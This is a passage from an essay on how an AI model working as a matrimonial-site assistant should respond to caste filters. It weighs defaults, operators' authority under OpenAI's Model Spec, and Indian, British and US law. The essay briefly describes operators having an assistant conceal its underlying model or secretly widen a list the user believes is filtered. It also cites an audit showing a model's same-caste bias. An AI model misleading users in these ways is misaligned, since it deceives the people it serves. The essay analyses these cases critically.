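The risk continues after the search. Shaadi.com shows members a list of people who recently viewed their profile, according to its *Help / FAQs* page. If she opens one of the added profiles out of curiosity, the man may find her name on that list and write to her, and her brother may read the message. A site that sends daily suggestions could also expose her, even if she never opens any profiles.

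The word "only" should therefore be enough for the assistant to exclude other castes from her results, daily suggestions and later searches until she changes her mind. For users who say "preferably" or "ideally", the assistant can list their own caste first, because they have asked for a ranking. Some people who say "only" have a softer preference than the word suggests, and this rule will give them a narrow search. But the assistant can reach many of them by briefly offering to include other castes, which is less risky than showing them profiles they didn't ask for.

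Searching across castes by default also carries a risk, because a woman who thinks caste is too obvious to mention could see a mixed list before she can narrow it. The assistant can reduce this risk by reading the conditions back to her before it shows any profiles: "I'll search by age, education and city. Anything to add?"

### Does every search need a default?

Critics call nudges paternalistic because they steer people towards what the designer thinks is good for them. A broader default is open to this criticism if the developer chose it in the hope that users would marry across caste and be happier, since few users want a software company to influence whom they marry.

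The usual reply is that the assistant has to do something when a user doesn't mention caste. It can show him everyone, show him some castes or ask him which he wants, and each of these may influence him. *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (Hutson, 2019) concludes that platforms "cannot remain neutral". According to Global Dating Insights' *From Academia*, a later study attributes platforms' reluctance to interfere in intimate choices to the mistaken belief that design and culture don't shape people's desires.

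This reply is weaker than it first appears, because needing some default doesn't make every default acceptable. Otherwise, a company could use the same argument to justify showing Brahmins other Brahmins by default. And if design shapes what users want, a broader default does too, so the developer can't claim that it only reveals what they already wanted.

A better reason to start with all castes is that the assistant treats other conditions the same way. If a user doesn't mention height, it shows him people of every height, and nobody takes this as advice about whom to marry. Showing all castes to a user who hasn't mentioned caste follows the same rule. A developer could adopt it without any view about intercaste marriage, and the user can narrow the search with a few words, so it would be hard to call the default interference with his choice, let alone paternalism.

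The reply doesn't support adding other castes after a user has said "only my caste". He has already chosen where the search starts, so the assistant no longer needs a default. If it adds the 300 anyway because they would be good for him, it is being paternalistic, because it overrides a clear instruction for his benefit, even if the override is mild. If it adds them for the sake of the people he excluded, it isn't being paternalistic, but the developer has to explain why many of those people would want to appear on his list.

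A developer that ranks people of other castes higher to promote intercaste marriage is doing more than searching across castes by default, and should tell users. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of the designer's intent among the features that can make a default more legitimate. The service could say "We put profiles from different communities near the top because we want to encourage intercaste marriage", next to a button that turns this ranking off.

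## Should the operator of the service decide?

A matrimonial site meant to encourage intercaste marriage and a site that serves a single caste could build their assistants on the same AI model and give them opposite instructions. Under an operator-dependent policy, the model's developer allows both. That can be reasonable, because the sites have different purposes and their users know which one they joined. But some instructions would harm users, or people the users never see, so the developer has to decide which instructions to prohibit.

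### Who can overrule whom

An assistant on a matrimonial site takes instructions from the developer that trained its model, from the operator and from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels:

- *Root*: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override.
- *System*: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, such as teenagers.
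- *Developer*: the operator's instructions. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".)
- *User*: the user's requests.
- *Guideline*: OpenAI's weakest defaults, which the context of a conversation can override.

When instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the one with higher authority. If a site tells its assistant not to search by caste and a user asks for Reddy grooms, it should follow the site's instruction. If the site hasn't mentioned caste, the assistant should apply the user's filter unless one of OpenAI's higher-ranking rules forbids it.

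OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on 18 August 2026. *Model Release Notes* says the August update mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do. It also refers to "a few other small changes", but mentions no changes to operators' authority, fairness or exclusion. OpenAI's rules are one company's way of dividing authority, and other developers have their own, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

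OpenAI aims to give operators "broad latitude" and expects competition to restrain them, since a business that restricts its users too much should lose them to rivals. But competition may not protect Dalits on a matrimonial site. The site may gain customers by hiding Dalit profiles from other members, and the Dalits it hides may never learn that they have a reason to leave.

OpenAI is also wary of paternalism, and prefers to make as many of its rules as possible easy to override. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a further reason for deferring to operators and users. It argues that if the company trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

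### What OpenAI's rules imply about caste

OpenAI bans hateful content about protected groups. Its list of examples covers race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability and ends in "etc.", but doesn't name caste. A separate fairness rule refers to "protected traits" without listing them. Anyone applying these rules to a caste filter has to reason from OpenAI's examples.

In the closest example, a user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people." The assistant should write the ad without the exclusion and tell the user it did so. If the user adds "No parents" instead, the assistant should include it. The ban on the racial exclusion comes from a root rule, so no operator can switch it off.

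If caste counts as a protected characteristic, an assistant should decline to write "No Scheduled Castes" in a marriage profile, even if the site's operator tells it to. It is less clear that it should refuse to apply the same condition as a search filter. Dalits who read the profile would see the insult, while a filter is normally visible only to the user. People also have a stronger claim to choose a spouse on any grounds they like than to choose a roommate that way. It is also unclear how the assistant should handle "only my caste", which names who is wanted rather than who is excluded.

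The fairness rule, which is also at root level, forbids the assistant from favoring people based on demographic details when helping users make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. A marriage search can't ignore every demographic detail, since nearly every user specifies a sex, so the rule must allow some of the conditions users state. It is debatable whether caste is one of them.

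The rule applies much more clearly to a preference that the assistant adds itself. In the audit by Naik and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano favoured same-caste matches when it took the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family. If a site used such ratings to order results for a user who had never mentioned caste, that would be hard to reconcile with the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully match its document.

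OpenAI is more definite about moral remarks. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should write the plan without first raising ethical questions. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't lecture a user who wants a caste filter. It may briefly point out that a request could conflict with the user's longer-term goals, but must then respect the user's decision. So if the user wants as many suitable matches as possible, the assistant may offer to include the 300 people from other castes who would consider him. But this permission is only a guideline, so an operator can tell the assistant not to make the offer.

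By default, the assistant should present several views on a contested moral question, but an operator can have it argue for one side. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it argues that case to a user who may not know about the instruction. A caste association could similarly have its assistant argue for marrying within the caste, and a reform group could have its assistant argue against it.

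### Is a caste filter "targeted or scaled exclusion"?

OpenAI also commits to what it calls red-line principles, which cover every use of its models. One is that it will not allow anyone to use the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", a phrase it does not define there.

The words fit caste filtering quite well. "No Scheduled Castes" targets a named group, and a model that runs caste searches for millions of users excludes people on a large scale. OpenAI introduces the principles by calling human rights paramount, and few practices have violated them for as long as untouchability.

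However, the same sentence also rules out manipulation, undermining human autonomy and eroding participation in civic processes. Listed alongside these, "exclusion" sounds like shutting people out of public life, which is different from privately choosing a spouse. A broad reading would also cover the millions of people who filter by age or religion when they look for a partner, since that is exclusion at scale too. If OpenAI forbade all such filtering under the red line, it would undermine the autonomy that the same line protects.

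The best way to separate the cases is by who makes the decision. Suppose a site has 100,000 users from castes other than the Scheduled Castes, and 50,000 of them set a caste filter. That is a lot of people filtering by caste, but each has made a choice about their own marriage. If the operator instead tells the assistant to leave Dalits out of all 100,000 users' results, it makes a single decision for everyone, including the 50,000 who never asked for a filter. That is scaled exclusion, and OpenAI should treat it as crossing the line.

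One user's request for "No Scheduled Castes" is harder to classify because it is targeted but not scaled, though the "or" in OpenAI's phrase suggests that targeting is enough. Even so, the commitment might not make an assistant refuse. The red line appears in the opening part of the document, where OpenAI sets out its aims. OpenAI explains that this part is not a direct instruction to the model, though it should help resolve ambiguities in the rules that follow, so the red line binds the company first.

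### One request in four products

Suppose the same man types "Show me only people from my caste" into four products.

| Product | What the operator could instruct | What he needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Sort by caste only where a profile states it | Which profiles didn't state a caste |
| Broad matrimonial site | Any of the six responses | Whether a caste condition is on, who set it and how to change it |
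| Caste-specific service | Search members, and filter by sub-caste on request | That everyone listed belongs to one caste |
| Dating app with no caste field | Don't filter by caste or guess it | That the app doesn't record caste, so his results are mixed |

A general chatbot has no pool of possible spouses, so the user would have to paste in profiles or send it to search a site. If the user pastes in 12 biodatas and only seven give a caste, the assistant can sort those seven and say that it can't place the other five. The developer of a general chatbot is often its operator too. OpenAI holds its own products, including ChatGPT, to a higher standard than its customers' products. It promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, but only encourages other operators to offer the same.

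On a broad matrimonial site, the user might get the 180 people of his own caste, those 180 followed by the 300 from other castes, or a mixed list with a note that the site doesn't search by caste. An operator could defend any of these as long as the user knows which one he has. OpenAI's rules mostly support telling him. When an operator's instruction changes an answer, the assistant must not apply it silently if that would mislead the user. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should say it can't answer in miles before giving the figure in kilometres.

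But an operator can get round this protection by marking its instructions confidential. Operators can also explicitly override the model's default of honesty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its bot "Fred" to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the bot is supposed to comply. OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies, which are separate from its instructions to the model. Under those instructions, a site might get its assistant to add people from other castes to a list that the user thinks is filtered.

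OpenAI points out that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products. That doesn't help someone looking for a spouse, because the profiles are on the matrimonial site and ChatGPT can't replace them.

On a caste-specific service, his filter removes nobody, because the service never admitted the 300 people from other castes. If he later asks about them, the assistant should tell him that the service lists only one caste. "No matches found" would be misleading, since he might conclude that nobody outside his caste would want to marry him. The service might also want its assistant to check whether new members belong to the caste. That is more troubling than the search, because the assistant would have to judge people by their surnames or question them about their families.

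If a dating app has no caste field, the assistant can only guess caste from clues such as surnames. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks to see only people from his own caste, who make up 180 of 1,000 profiles. If the assistant recognises 80% of them and wrongly includes 10% of the other 820, he would get 226 profiles, of which 82, more than a third, belonged to other castes. He would also miss 36 people he had asked to see. The operator should tell the assistant not to guess caste, and the assistant should explain to the user why his list includes people from other castes.

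### Filters that operators have removed and added

Operators can change their filters quickly when they want to. Shaadi.com removed its skin-tone filter in June 2020, and Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, removed its ethnicity filter the same year. Both companies may have been responding to public pressure, since there were worldwide protests against racism that year.

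However, Shaadi.com kept its caste filter. A few months earlier, it had defended asking about "community" as a way to judge whether two people's lifestyles would fit, a defence it could hardly have made for skin tone. Caste also matters much more to its business than skin tone does, because many families come to a matrimonial company to find someone of their own caste. The removals in 2020 are therefore weak evidence that operators would give up caste filters voluntarily.

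Some newer services have moved the other way. In July 2026, a columnist in The Indian Express wrote that popular dating and matchmaking platforms for younger Indians had introduced features for disclosing caste or filtering by it. She didn't name or count the platforms, so her column doesn't show how common this is. She did describe one service for Brahmins, Brahman Connect, which she found through an Instagram advertisement for a singles event. It looked like any other brand aimed at people in their twenties and offered mixers, friendship circles, professional connections and a matrimonial section.

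The columnist accepts that the platforms may only be meeting existing demand, but she objects that they present caste as one more compatibility preference, next to age, profession and hobbies. An operator makes that choice when it designs the form, before any user has expressed a wish. If a dating app for people who choose their own partners adds a caste field, it also gives its assistant a new criterion to filter by.

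### Should operators have the last word?

An operator usually knows better than the developer what a request means. On a site for Tamil Brahmins, "someone from our community" probably corresponds to a field in the database, while in a general chatbot it could mean many things. The operator also knows which communities its members list, what they have complained about recently, and which national laws it must obey. A developer writing one rule for every product would get many of these details wrong.

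Operators can also sometimes be held to account. When The Sunday Times tested Shaadi.com with a Brahmin profile, the company had to explain its defaults publicly. A family that dislikes a site's policy can complain or leave, which is easier than persuading an AI company to retrain a model. But someone has to notice the problem first, and people hidden by a caste filter aren't told about it.

An operator is also not a neutral judge of what its users need. Many users still insist on caste, and a site that removed the filter would risk losing them. Similarly, in a simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, some daters gave up when the race filter was removed. The profit doesn't show that caste filters are wrong, since a business can make money from something harmless, but it is a reason to be careful when a company defends its settings by pointing to what its customers want.

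Splitting the decision also makes it easier to avoid blame. Suppose a Dalit woman discovers that a site's assistant has never shown her profile to a Brahmin, even though many Brahmins on the site hadn't set a caste filter. The operator might blame the model for ranking her low, and the developer might reply that the operator chose how to use the model's ratings. In Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, each contributor answers for their own contribution, so neither company could clear itself by blaming the other. The operator is responsible for using a ranking it could have tested, and the developer is responsible for selling a model with a bias it could have foreseen.

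Such disputes would be easier to settle if the site recorded, for each search, whether a caste condition came from the user, the site's settings or the model. In this woman's case, the record would show that the users had set no condition, so the companies would have to look at the settings and the ranking.

Another objection is that the same model will behave in opposite ways for different operators, but this isn't always a fault. A translator who works for both a church and its critics isn't a hypocrite if both clients know what she does. It can be similarly acceptable for an assistant to search only among Brahmins on a Brahmin site and encourage inter-caste marriages on a reformist one, as long as its users know about it.

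The difference is harder to defend when two broad sites have similar users but only one lists Dalits last. One way to test an instruction is to ask whether the operator would print it on its sign-up page. "We list only Brahmins" and "We encourage marriages across caste" both pass, but few companies would print "We show Dalits last". The test won't stop an operator that is proud of its prejudice, so the developer also needs some rules that apply even to instructions an operator would publish.

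### Rules that no operator could change

The developer should forbid its model to filter or rank by caste unless the user asks. This rule would stop a site from copying a user's own caste into his partner preferences and treating the entry as his wish. A caste-specific service could still search its own members, because they knew about the restriction when they joined.

The model should also never guess a person's caste, whether to sort candidates or to check new members. Even a correct guess can expose someone who chose not to disclose their caste. Operators would lose little, since they can ask members an optional question about caste.

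Users should always be able to find out whether caste affected the list they see. This rule would go further than OpenAI's rules, because an operator couldn't avoid it by marking an instruction confidential. The site could keep the details of its ranking secret, but its assistant couldn't mislead users about whether a list had been filtered by caste.

Users' privacy from their own families also needs protection. Relatives manage many matrimonial profiles, and an operator might think it helpful for the assistant to tell parents when their daughter asks about men of other castes. This would be dangerous for some women. OpenAI already has a root rule against sharing private data without explicit authorisation, and a developer could add that a parent who pays for the account can't give that authorisation for an adult daughter.

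Finally, permission to filter by caste should cover only marriage. Brahman Connect offers professional contacts alongside its matrimonial section, so an assistant on a service like that could easily be asked to find a Brahmin accountant or a Brahmin tenant. The argument that nobody has a right to marry a particular person doesn't apply to jobs and flats.

Under these rules, an operator could still choose any of the six responses to a stated caste filter, but it couldn't secretly widen a search. A ban on excluding Dalits would be more controversial because it would overrule users as well as operators. OpenAI's roommate example is a precedent for such a ban, but users could get round the ban by listing every other caste. The developer could reasonably start by barring the model from writing such exclusions into profiles or deciding which castes count as "upper", since the model itself would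 then be writing the insult or ranking the castes.

Rules for the model can't control the rest of a site's software. An operator could write a database query that excludes every Dalit profile and then ask the model to rank the people who remain. The model would follow all of the rules above, and nothing in its input would show that anyone was missing. OpenAI acknowledges that its document describes only the model, and it relies on usage policies and monitoring for the rest of the product. To prevent this kind of exclusion, a developer would have to forbid it in its contract with the operator and have an auditor inspect the query.

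## Can one rule hold across countries and kinds of filter?

A developer that writes one rule for caste filters has to apply it in countries with different laws, and to users who filter by religion, race or language instead. India, Britain and the United States all let people marry within their caste. All three also limit how businesses treat customers, but differ on whether those limits cover caste.

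### Caste in Indian law

Article 15 of India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds such as religion, race and caste, and forbids anyone to keep people out of shops, restaurants and hotels on the same grounds. Article 17 abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice "in any form".

Neither article limits whom a person may marry. In *Lata Singh v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2006), a woman's brothers had threatened her and her husband's family after she married outside her caste. The Supreme Court held that an adult can marry anyone she likes, and told the police to protect such couples. That freedom includes marrying within her caste, though the court added that intercaste marriages were in the national interest because they would help destroy the caste system.

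The legal position of businesses is less settled, because India has no single national law against discrimination by private companies. In *Indian Medical Association v Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court read "shops" in Article 15 broadly enough to include private service providers. The Protection of Civil Rights Act 1955 also makes it a crime to refuse someone a service on the ground of untouchability. A matrimonial site that turned Dalit customers away would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. The position of a site that accepts them but lets other members filter them out is much less clear, because the members are doing the refusing.

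The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act 1989 punishes people outside these groups who commit any of a list of abuses against their members, such as deliberately humiliating them in public view. Turning down a marriage partner isn't on the list. A published profile that insults Dalits comes closer to what the Act covers than a search filter, which no Dalit sees.

The Indian government also encourages marriages across caste. Under a scheme launched in 2013, it offered 250,000 rupees (2.5 lakh) to couples in which only one partner belonged to a Scheduled Caste, and several states run their own schemes. This policy gives a developer only limited support for a broader default, because the government pays people who have already chosen each other, and voters can remove that government.

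### Is caste matching illegal in Britain?

Caste matching isn't clearly illegal in Britain, and some forms of it are probably lawful. Readers could easily have concluded that it was illegal from newspaper reports of the test of Shaadi.com with a Brahmin profile.

The main law is the *Equality Act 2010*. Dhanda, Waughray and colleagues (2014) explain in *Caste in Britain*, a legal review for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), that conduct must meet three conditions to be unlawful discrimination. It must happen because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. It must occur in a field the Act regulates, such as employment or services. And it must be a type of conduct the Act prohibits, such as direct discrimination or harassment.

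The Act doesn't regulate whom people choose to marry, so a Londoner who asks to see only Iyers does nothing unlawful under it, whatever the legal status of caste. The Act prohibits knowingly helping another person to discriminate unlawfully, but a site that applies his filter doesn't break this rule, because his own choice is lawful.

The site's own conduct is a separate matter, because the Act covers services provided on websites. It is less clear whether the Act covers caste. It defines race as including colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. In 2010 Parliament gave ministers the power to add caste to the definition, and the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* turned that power into a duty. No minister has carried it out. In 2018 the government decided to rely on court decisions instead and announced that it would repeal the duty, according to Humanists UK's *Caste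 discrimination*, but the duty was still in the Act in April 2026.

The leading British decision is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Chandhok & Anor v Tirkey* (2014). Ms Tirkey, a domestic worker from India, claimed that her employers had mistreated her partly because they considered her low caste. They argued that the law couldn't yet cover caste because Parliament had arranged to add it separately. The tribunal disagreed. It held that caste isn't a ground of its own, but that "ethnic origins" is broad enough to include descent, so the facts behind a caste claim can sometimes fall within it. Someone who claims caste discrimination in Britain must therefore show that her caste is tied to her ethnic origins, and another tribunal might find that it isn't. In 2012, a tribunal had rejected a claim by a man of the Pakistani Arain caste, partly because it thought his complaint was really about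 class.

The government has not gone further. Parallel Parliament's *Castes* (2025) records that on 22 December 2025 the minister Seema Malhotra confirmed that claimants could rely on the Tirkey judgment and said the government was considering whether that was enough. A promised bill on race equality had still not reached Parliament by 12 May 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026). The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, brought a revised code of practice for services into force on 5 August. Its *Equality Act 2010 draft code of practice for services public functions* (2026) confirms that ethnic origins can include caste. The EHRC's *Services Code of Practice comes into force* (2026) explains that the code makes no new law, but courts must consider any part that seems relevant.

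Suppose a Dalit member sues a matrimonial site and the court accepts that her caste is part of her ethnic origins. Under the draft code, less favourable treatment can include being "deprived of a choice or excluded from an opportunity". Deliberately separating people by race always counts as less favourable treatment. The draft gives the example of a youth club that admits black members on some days and white members on others. It contrasts this with a club where everyone is welcome at every session and some boys choose to keep apart.

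A site that shows Brahmins only other Brahmins by default resembles the first club, while one that waits for its members to set a filter is more like the second. This is only an analogy, since no British court seems to have ruled on either kind of site, but it suggests that a caste condition is riskier when the company chooses it than when the user does. A developer could also be at risk if it knew that an operator was discriminating unlawfully and helped it to do so.

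A service for a single caste may also be lawful. Dhanda and colleagues worked out how the Act's exceptions would apply if caste became an aspect of race. A business could run a service used mainly by one caste, but could refuse other people only if serving them was impracticable. A private association with at least 25 members and a real selection process could restrict its membership by caste, though not by colour, the one aspect of race that this exception leaves out.

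### Dating services in American law

American federal civil rights laws don't name caste. In February 2023, Seattle became the first US city to ban caste discrimination, covering employment, housing and public accommodations (businesses open to the public). Its ordinance defines caste partly by endogamy, or marriage within the group, and the British draft code does the same. Both definitions reflect what Ambedkar recognised, that castes last because their members marry each other, but neither text regulates whom people marry.

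California nearly followed when its legislature passed SB 403, a bill to name caste in the state's discrimination laws, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2023. He called it unnecessary, saying those laws already covered caste discrimination under categories such as ancestry. The British government had similarly argued that existing law could cover it. In both places, a victim of caste discrimination may have to persuade a court that caste falls under another category.

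California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses to serve everyone equally, regardless of traits such as race, religion, ancestry and sexual orientation. Gay customers used it against dating companies. In 2010 eHarmony, which had matched only men with women, settled a class action by making its separate service for gay men and lesbians easier to reach. In 2016 the owner of ChristianMingle settled a similar case and agreed to open its sites to people seeking a partner of the same sex. Settlements don't bind other courts, and these cases weren't about caste. But the settlements gave customers access to a service without making any user consider a partner they didn't want.

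A case about flatmates is closer to the problem of filters. In *Fair Housing Council v Roommate.com* (2012), a federal appeals court held that housing discrimination law doesn't cover a person's choice of whom to live with, so the website hadn't broken housing law by letting users sort one another by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children.

None of the three legal systems clearly prohibits an assistant from applying a filter that a user has stated for his own marriage, but the developer still has to decide whether the assistant should apply it.

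### The same request with other filters

If the user asks to filter by a trait other than caste, we can compare that request with a caste filter on four points: whether the trait carries an inherited rank, whether people who have it share a way of life, whether others have historically used it to exclude people, and whom this filter would exclude.

| Request | Inherited rank | Shared practice | History of exclusion | Who is left out |
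|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only Iyers" | Yes, a high one | Fairly strong | Severe, against castes lower down | Everyone else |
| "Any upper caste" | Yes | Weak | Severe | Lower castes and Dalits |
| "Only Muslims" | Not from the religion | Strong for the observant | Often against Muslims | Everyone else |
| "Only Jews" | Not from the religion | Strong for the observant | Severe, against Jews | Everyone else |
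| "Only Punjabis" | Usually not | Fairly strong | Varies by place | Everyone else |
| "Only white people" | Yes, in racist thinking | Weak | Severe, against other races | Everyone else |
| "Only fair skin" | Often treated as one | None | Severe | Darker people of every community |
| "Only Tamil speakers" | No | Direct | Varies by place | Anyone who hasn't learned Tamil |

These judgements are rough, and a user may have reasons that don't fit them, but the two caste requests differ a good deal. "Only Iyers" has much in common with "only Punjabis", while "any upper caste" is closer to "only white people". The upper castes are as mixed as white people, who include Finns and Greeks with no shared language or church.

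A site that drops its skin-tone filter can therefore defend keeping a jati filter, but an "upper castes" button is open to the same objection as the skin-tone filter.

"Only Tamil speakers" is the easiest of these requests to defend, because it states what the user wants and an outsider can learn the language. But a user who turns down fluent Tamil speakers because their grandparents spoke Telugu is misusing it to filter by descent.

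A rule written only for Indian castes would also miss similar systems elsewhere. Dhanda and colleagues cite a 2006 immigration case in which a British tribunal described the Galgala, a Somali clan, as low caste. A Somali user who asks for "no Galgala" is making much the same request as an Indian user who asks for "No Scheduled Castes". The United Nations committee on racial discrimination covers both by treating caste as one of several systems of inherited status. A developer could likewise write its rule to cover systems of inherited status.

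### When is it arbitrary to allow "Jewish only" but refuse caste?

People who defend treating religion differently usually argue that it affects how a couple live. An observant Jewish woman may want a husband who keeps the Sabbath and will raise their children as Jews. A Muslim man may want a wife who will fast with him during Ramadan. Bedi notes that people can also convert. A preference for "any upper caste" doesn't concern how a couple will live, and people can't convert to another caste, so an assistant could reasonably decline that request while searching for Muslims or Jews.

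The defence is weaker when the user isn't religious. Suppose a Londoner never goes to synagogue, eats what he likes, and wants a wife with a Jewish mother because his family has always married Jews. He is asking about ancestry. Britain's Supreme Court faced a similar question in a Jewish school's admissions case, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal discusses in its Tirkey judgment. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, either through their mothers or by Orthodox conversion. It turned away a boy whose mother had converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. The court held that the school had discriminated by ethnic origin, even though its rule came from religious law.

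The secular Londoner's request is much like that of a woman who wants a husband from her own small jati. Both care about descent and want their community to continue, and both may follow its customs only loosely. If an assistant helps him and refuses her, it can't justify the difference by pointing to shared practice.

The developer could instead point to differences in rank and history. Jews have often married each other as a persecuted minority, while a Brahmin's marriage within his caste helps to preserve a privileged group. This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to a Valmiki woman who wants a Valmiki husband, because Valmikis are a Dalit community. A rule that refuses all caste filters looks most arbitrary in a case like hers, because it was meant to protect Dalits but would deny her something it allows the Londoner, although both come from groups that others have excluded.

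A religious label can also conceal a caste condition. Dhanda and colleagues point out that someone who discriminates against an Ambedkarite Buddhist (a Dalit who followed Ambedkar in leaving Hinduism) may have nothing against a Buddhist from Sri Lanka. Some Dalits have escaped the stigma of their caste by forming religious groups, such as the Ravidassias. If an assistant refuses "no Dalits" but applies "no Ravidassias" because Ravidassia is a religion, it allows much of the caste filtering that its rule forbids. A user who asks for "only Muslims" may also go on to name a *biradari*, an extended kinship group that can work like a caste, since many British Muslims of South Asian origin marry within one.

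"Only Muslims" is also a different request from "anyone but Muslims". A user who makes the second request accepts Hindus, Christians, Sikhs and atheists, so he can't be looking for a shared faith. He may worry about how his family would treat a Muslim wife, but his request singles out one group in the same way as "No Scheduled Castes". A developer that refuses one of these filters but applies the other should have a better reason than "religion is different".

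Legal categories don't provide that reason. British courts recognise an ethnic group mainly by its long shared history and cultural tradition. Sikhs and Jews pass this test, so the law can protect them as ethnic groups as well as religions. In a 1988 appeal, Muslims failed it because they speak many languages and come from many places. Dhanda and colleagues think that a single jati might pass but that Dalits as a whole might not, for much the same reason as Muslims. Dalits share a history of being excluded. A test for shared culture is a poor guide for a rule about exclusion because it is least certain to protect them.

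It can also matter who is excluding whom. In a Canadian case that Dhanda and colleagues describe, a Ravidassia temple society in Vancouver refused membership to two higher-caste Hindus because they didn't belong to the Chamar caste, which was once treated as untouchable. The tribunal dismissed their complaint because the society was a private religious and cultural organisation, so it didn't have to decide whether excluding the powerful is less serious than excluding the weak. A developer does have to decide that if it wants its assistant to help a Dalit woman find a Dalit husband but decline a request for "any upper caste".

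### Whose culture should an assistant respect?

Cultural relativism works badly as a guide to caste filters. It is the view that whether an act is right depends on the norms of the society where it takes place, which implies that an American company should not judge how families in Chennai arrange marriages. But Indians disagree about caste, so there is no single norm to apply. The view also gives no clear answer for a woman who grew up in London with parents from Chennai, because she belongs to two societies.

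A better objection to outsiders' rules than relativism is that the developer's staff may know little about caste, and Indians didn't elect them. They may also be harsher on foreign habits than on their own. If an assistant criticises Indians for filtering by caste but helps Americans filter by race or university without comment, Indian users can fairly conclude that the rule singles them out.

This objection also has a colonial history. British officials counted and ranked castes in their censuses of India. Dhanda and colleagues report that many British Hindus now publicly reject negative, colonial accounts of their religion. Some Hindu groups opposed adding caste to the Equality Act, partly because they expected people would then have to declare their caste on official forms. Humanists UK, which supports the change, doubts this would happen.

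However, opposition to caste is itself South Asian, and Dalits have led much of it. Indians, including Ambedkar, wrote Article 17. Kshama Sawant, who proposed Seattle's ordinance, was born in India, and Dalit groups campaigned for it. In Britain, the campaigners include the Dalit Solidarity Network and CasteWatch UK. When the government declined to change the law, CasteWatch UK's chair, Satpal Muman, accused it of holding Parliament in contempt, The Hindu reported. The University of Wolverhampton's *Tackling Caste Discrimination in the Diaspora* describes hostility to the campaign from caste-privileged groups.

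An assistant that applies "No Scheduled Castes" out of respect for Indian culture is therefore taking a side within that culture, usually the side of the people with more power. The Dalits whom the filter hides belong to that culture as much as the user does. Calling caste a Hindu matter and leaving it to Hindus would be just as wrong, because castes exist in all the major religious communities of South Asia.

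This doesn't show that the assistant should refuse every caste filter. The campaigners have mostly asked for protection in public life. Warinder Juss, an MP, called on behalf of his Wolverhampton constituents for a change in the law to cover employment and public services, including education, according to Parallel Parliament's *Equality Act 2010* (2025). Someone can support that change and still think that whom people marry is their own affair.

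Dalits also disagree with one another. Dhanda and colleagues describe young British Asians who take pride in their jati, some because they want an identity that challenges the dominant religious groups. In India, Dalit communities have ranked one another and sometimes enforced those distinctions as strictly as the line between Dalits and everyone else. A Dalit user might ask for "Dalits, but not Valmikis". A developer needs to consult both campaigners and its existing users before it writes a rule, because campaigners alone would tell it little about her views, and users alone might tell it little about the views of the people they exclude.

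### A user in Chennai and a user in London

People who ask for a consistent rule may want the same words to get the same response everywhere, or they may want a single principle that can produce different responses when the facts differ.

Suppose a man in Chennai and a man in London both type "Only Iyers". The man in Chennai is searching the invented database from earlier, where 180 people of his own caste and 300 from other castes would accept him. For the man in London, suppose only 200 profiles fit his age, education and city. Of those, six Iyers and 90 people from other communities would accept him.

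A developer that wants identical outputs might have the assistant apply the filter in both cities and add nothing, so the man in Chennai gets 180 profiles and the Londoner gets six. Alternatively, the developer could adopt the principle that the assistant should tell users about other people who would accept them whenever a filter leaves fewer than 20 profiles. Only the Londoner would then be told, because of his number of matches rather than his nationality. A man in a small Indian town with six matches would be told too.

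Now suppose both men ask for "No Scheduled Castes". The Indian government publishes a list for Tamil Nadu, so the assistant can look up which communities the Chennai user means. British law has no such list. A candidate born in London may never have had an official caste status, and the assistant might have to guess her caste from her surname or her grandparents' village. If a developer forbids its assistant to guess anyone's caste, the assistant can carry out the request in Chennai but not always in London.

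The ease of finding a list in Chennai doesn't make the request more acceptable there. The request excludes the same group, with the same inherited rank and history, in both cities. If the developer objects to singling out Dalits, that objection applies equally in each city, so in this case the assistant should respond the same way in both.

The law can be a good reason to treat users in different countries differently. The Equality Act might restrict the defaults a site sets for the Londoner, but it normally has no effect outside the United Kingdom, so it probably wouldn't protect someone searching in Chennai. Assumptions about the user are a bad reason. A developer can't rely on people in India expecting caste filters, on people in Britain finding them shocking, or on a woman being safe from her brothers because she lives in London. Dhanda and colleagues report that some young British Asians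 grow up with parents who direct them towards partners from their own jati.

One way to separate good reasons for varying the response between countries from bad ones is to imagine that the Chennai user moves to London and repeats his search the next day. The developer can tell him if the response changed because the law is different or because fewer Iyers live nearby. But if it changed because the assistant now treats him as a Westerner, the developer was responding to a stereotype.

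Identical outputs have the advantage that anyone can check them by sending the same message from two cities and comparing the replies. A principle is harder to check, because a developer can usually think of some fact to excuse a difference afterwards. The developer should therefore write down in advance which facts may change a response, such as the local law or the number of matches, so that an auditor can treat any other difference as a fault.
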